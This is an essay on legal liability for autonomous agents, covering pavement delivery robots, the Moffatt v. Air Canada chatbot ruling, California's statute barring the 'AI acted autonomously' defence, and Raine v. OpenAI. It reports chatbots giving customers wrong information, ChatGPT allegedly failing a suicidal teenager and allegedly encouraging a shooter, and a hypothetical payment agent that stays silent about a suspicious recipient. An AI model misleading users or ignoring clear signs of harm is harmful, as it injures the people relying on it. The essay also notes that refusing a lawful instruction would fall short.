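Jurors in a road case can draw on traffic law, their own driving experience and extensive crash data, and the victim is usually a stranger who never agreed to the risk. Much of this is missing where other autonomous agents operate.

| | Road vehicles | Pavement robots | Chatbots and software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written code | Detailed traffic law | A few local conditions | Mostly the company's own terms of use |
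| People at risk | Mainly strangers | Mainly strangers | Mainly users, sometimes strangers |
| Human comparator | Careful driver | Someone pushing a handcart | Varies with the task |
| Record of harm | Police reports, insurance claims, mandatory company reports | News stories and company logs | Lawsuits and company logs |

### Robots on the pavement

Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry food and parcels along pavements at roughly walking pace, mostly without a person steering them. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a therapist with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter home through West Hollywood when he met a Serve Robotics robot. In Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter*, he says the robot kept blocking him and, once he got past, cut him off and stopped, so his scooter hit it. He says it then backed into him.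 His video had more than 26 million views in under two weeks, according to The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025), and it brought him hateful attacks as well as sympathy.

Serve said its robot came to a full stop after trying to give the man on the mobility scooter the right of way, according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025). Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter* adds that the company denied the robot had reversed, said it stopped because it had wrongly predicted what he would do, and promised an accessibility council to advise the company.

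Chaney was behaving lawfully and quite normally. California counts a disabled person on a motorised scooter as a pedestrian. The result under the careful-human standard depends on which of the two accounts is right. People who meet on a pavement often step the same way without being negligent, so a single misreading followed by a stop might be excusable. If the robot got in his way repeatedly, a careful person with a handcart would have pulled over after the first time and let him pass. A robotaxi can usually make an uncertain situation safer by stopping, but stopping a metre in front of a scooter on a pavement causes the collision, because the rider can't sidestep. A good pavement robot would have to recognise scooters and treat them differently from people on foot, so Serve would have a harder time defending the robot's conduct under the higher machine benchmark.

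The case for strict liability is a little weaker for delivery robots than for road vehicles, because a robot at walking pace is only a modest threat to a healthy adult. It is a much greater threat to someone on crutches, and a careless defendant is generally liable for the whole injury even when the victim was unusually fragile.

In 2024 a Starship delivery robot reversed into a woman, who fell badly, and then backed into her again, as Futurism reported. Another robot stopped on a kerb ramp and blocked a wheelchair user who was crossing the road from getting on to the pavement. A negligence claim would not help her unless she was hurt, because the tort compensates injury, not obstruction. In Estonia a robot strayed into traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). Once a robot enters the carriageway,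 traffic law applies and the answers for road vehicles hold almost unchanged.

McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains that the robots too often don't understand the rules of the road or the pavement, though pavements have few rules. Florida's statute gives a delivery robot a pedestrian's rights and duties, but the robot must yield to pedestrians and must not "unreasonably interfere" with them, and its operator must carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance. San Francisco went further in 2017, restricting robots to testing under permit, at no more than 3 miles per hour and with a person nearby. A rule about yielding would have helped somebody in Chaney's position, since a robot that stops in front of a scooter has not yielded, regardless of why it stopped. The ban on unreasonable interference, however, leaves a jury to decide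 what is unreasonable.

Local politicians can also keep the robots out. One Chicago politician said he would not allow them in his district, a few weeks before a Serve robot smashed through a glass bus shelter elsewhere in the city, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. Other cities are exploring agreements under which the companies would share data, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). If those agreements covered near misses with wheelchairs and scooters, cities would soon know more about these encounters than anyone knows about encounters with people pushing trolleys in the road.

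### A wrong answer from a chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused a refund.

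British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation and applied the standard that a company must take reasonable care to ensure that its statements to customers are accurate and not misleading. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

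The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. Rivers found that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot reasonably and did not reduce the damages for carelessness.

He did not need a legal fiction like Widen and Koopman's computer driver, because the company itself owed the duty. Air Canada offered no evidence of how the chatbot worked or how often it went wrong, and he inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the airline's silence, which in practice comes close to strict liability. An airline that could show careful testing and one error in 10,000 answers would have a better case, though I doubt many tribunals would deny the customer a few hundred dollars.

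Small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts, and Moffatt's question was ordinary. Suppose a passenger had instead asked whether the bereavement fare covered the funeral of a neighbour who had raised her. A confident wrong answer would not warn her that her question was unusual, and the airline could have programmed its chatbot to pass such questions to staff, just as a robotaxi company can keep its cars out of floods. Both points would weaken an argument by the airline that nobody should rely on a chatbot for such an unusual question.

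### The defence of autonomy

California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used artificial intelligence may not argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute's definition of AI covers systems that influence physical as well as virtual environments, so it should include robotaxis and delivery robots.

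The section began as a bill, AB 316. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reports no known case of a defendant using such a defence successfully, and gives Air Canada as an example of one who tried. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared judges would exclude any evidence about an automated system. The California Legislature responded with amendments in September 2025. The final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

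A hypothetical case illustrates the statute's effect. Jurors value a loss at $100,000 and would assign 30% of the blame to the developer, 20% to the business that used the software, 10% to the injured user and 40% to the AI. The AI has no money, so if jurors could assign it a share and each defendant paid only its own share, the user would collect $50,000. Under the statute, the jurors must divide all the blame among the other three. If they kept the same proportions, the developer would owe $50,000 and the business about $33,000, so the user would collect about $83,000.

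A developer may no longer argue that the software acted by itself, but may still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the user did. The second argument is the important one when the user's behaviour was lawful but unusual. The ban on the first argument took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow. Courts have yet to settle the boundary between the two arguments.

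### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* include negligence and strict product liability. Together, the claims draw on versions of all three standards applied to driving.

The parents argue that a trusted human might have responded with concern and encouraged him to get professional help. They also argue that a safer system was available, because earlier versions of ChatGPT had refused to discuss self-harm, and the company still firmly refused requests that infringed copyright. Their negligence claim compares the company with "a reasonable company exercising ordinary care", which they say would have kept the earlier rule or built in automatic shutdowns and referrals to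 help. Their strict liability claim also relies on what an ordinary consumer would expect. They maintain throughout that he used the product in a reasonably foreseeable way.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Its court filing said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that any cause lay in his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by Futurism. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats, which needed more context. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming the teenager for using ChatGPT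 "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management (2025) reported.

The misuse defence depends partly on OpenAI's terms of service. These differ from traffic law, which legislators write for everybody, because the company writes them itself and users click past them. Breaking a term is usually no offence, so conduct can breach the terms and still be lawful. California courts treat misuse as a complete defence only when it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If a ban in the terms is evidence of foreseeability at all, it would tend to help the plaintiff, because companies seldom forbid conduct they have not thought of.

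Scale also weakens the argument that a user's behavior was unforeseeable. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them behaved in a particular unusual way in a given week, that would be about 9,000 people. Foreseeability doesn't settle causation, though. A jury would still have to weigh OpenAI's argument that the death had other causes, using the full transcripts.

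The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined 12 such cases in February and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No jury appears to have heard any of them. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims, which depend on what a reasonable company would have done, would remain.

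In a Florida federal case, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The case does not concern unusual but lawful behavior, since the shooter's conduct was criminal, but it tests how far a chatbot company's duty extends to people who never used the product or accepted its terms.

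### A clerk or another system?

The American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, which Geistfeld is drafting, began in 2024. The Institute is writing principles, which it uses where the law is too new or unsettled to summarize. They will not bind any court, and no final text appears to exist yet. Geistfeld's own rule for cars would be hard to extend to software because it compares a fleet with conventional vehicles, and a chatbot that books flights, writes code and keeps lonely people company has no single human accident rate to be compared with.

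A court will probably have to choose a comparator for each task. Suppose a widow tells a software agent with access to her bank account to give $40,000, most of her savings, to a man she met that week. The gift is odd but lawful, and it is her money. The agent sends the money, and the man disappears.

The obvious human comparison is an employee or a bank clerk, whom the law expects to follow instructions. In *Philipp v. Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a customer into sending £700,000 abroad, and the UK Supreme Court held that a bank has no general duty to question a customer's clear instruction to pay from her own account. American agency law likewise requires agents to follow lawful instructions, but also to pass on facts that the person instructing them would want to know. A careful assistant would therefore mention that the man's account was two days old, if she knew it, and then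 make the payment. By that standard, the software agent was negligent if it noticed the account's age and said nothing, but not merely because it made the payment. Refusing to pay would also have fallen short of the standard.

The agent is easier to compare with rival systems than a vehicle is. Testers can give the same instruction to five rival agents a thousand times each and count how often each one checks before paying, which costs far less than track tests with a dummy trolley. If the rivals checked 990 times and this one 400, the widow would have strong evidence. But she would need the version that made her payment, and companies often replace their models. If none of the rivals ever checked, the careful assistant would still be the minimum standard.

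A human comparator is least useful where no person could make the same mistake. Suppose someone asks an assistant to phone everybody in their address book and say they have moved. After a few baffled replies, the assistant will realise that the list includes people his employer last dealt with 20 years ago. Software can email all 4,000 contacts before anyone answers. Sending ten emails and waiting for replies would be a sensible precaution, but it would not occur to a jury picturing a clerk, because a clerk works slowly enough to notice the problem without it.
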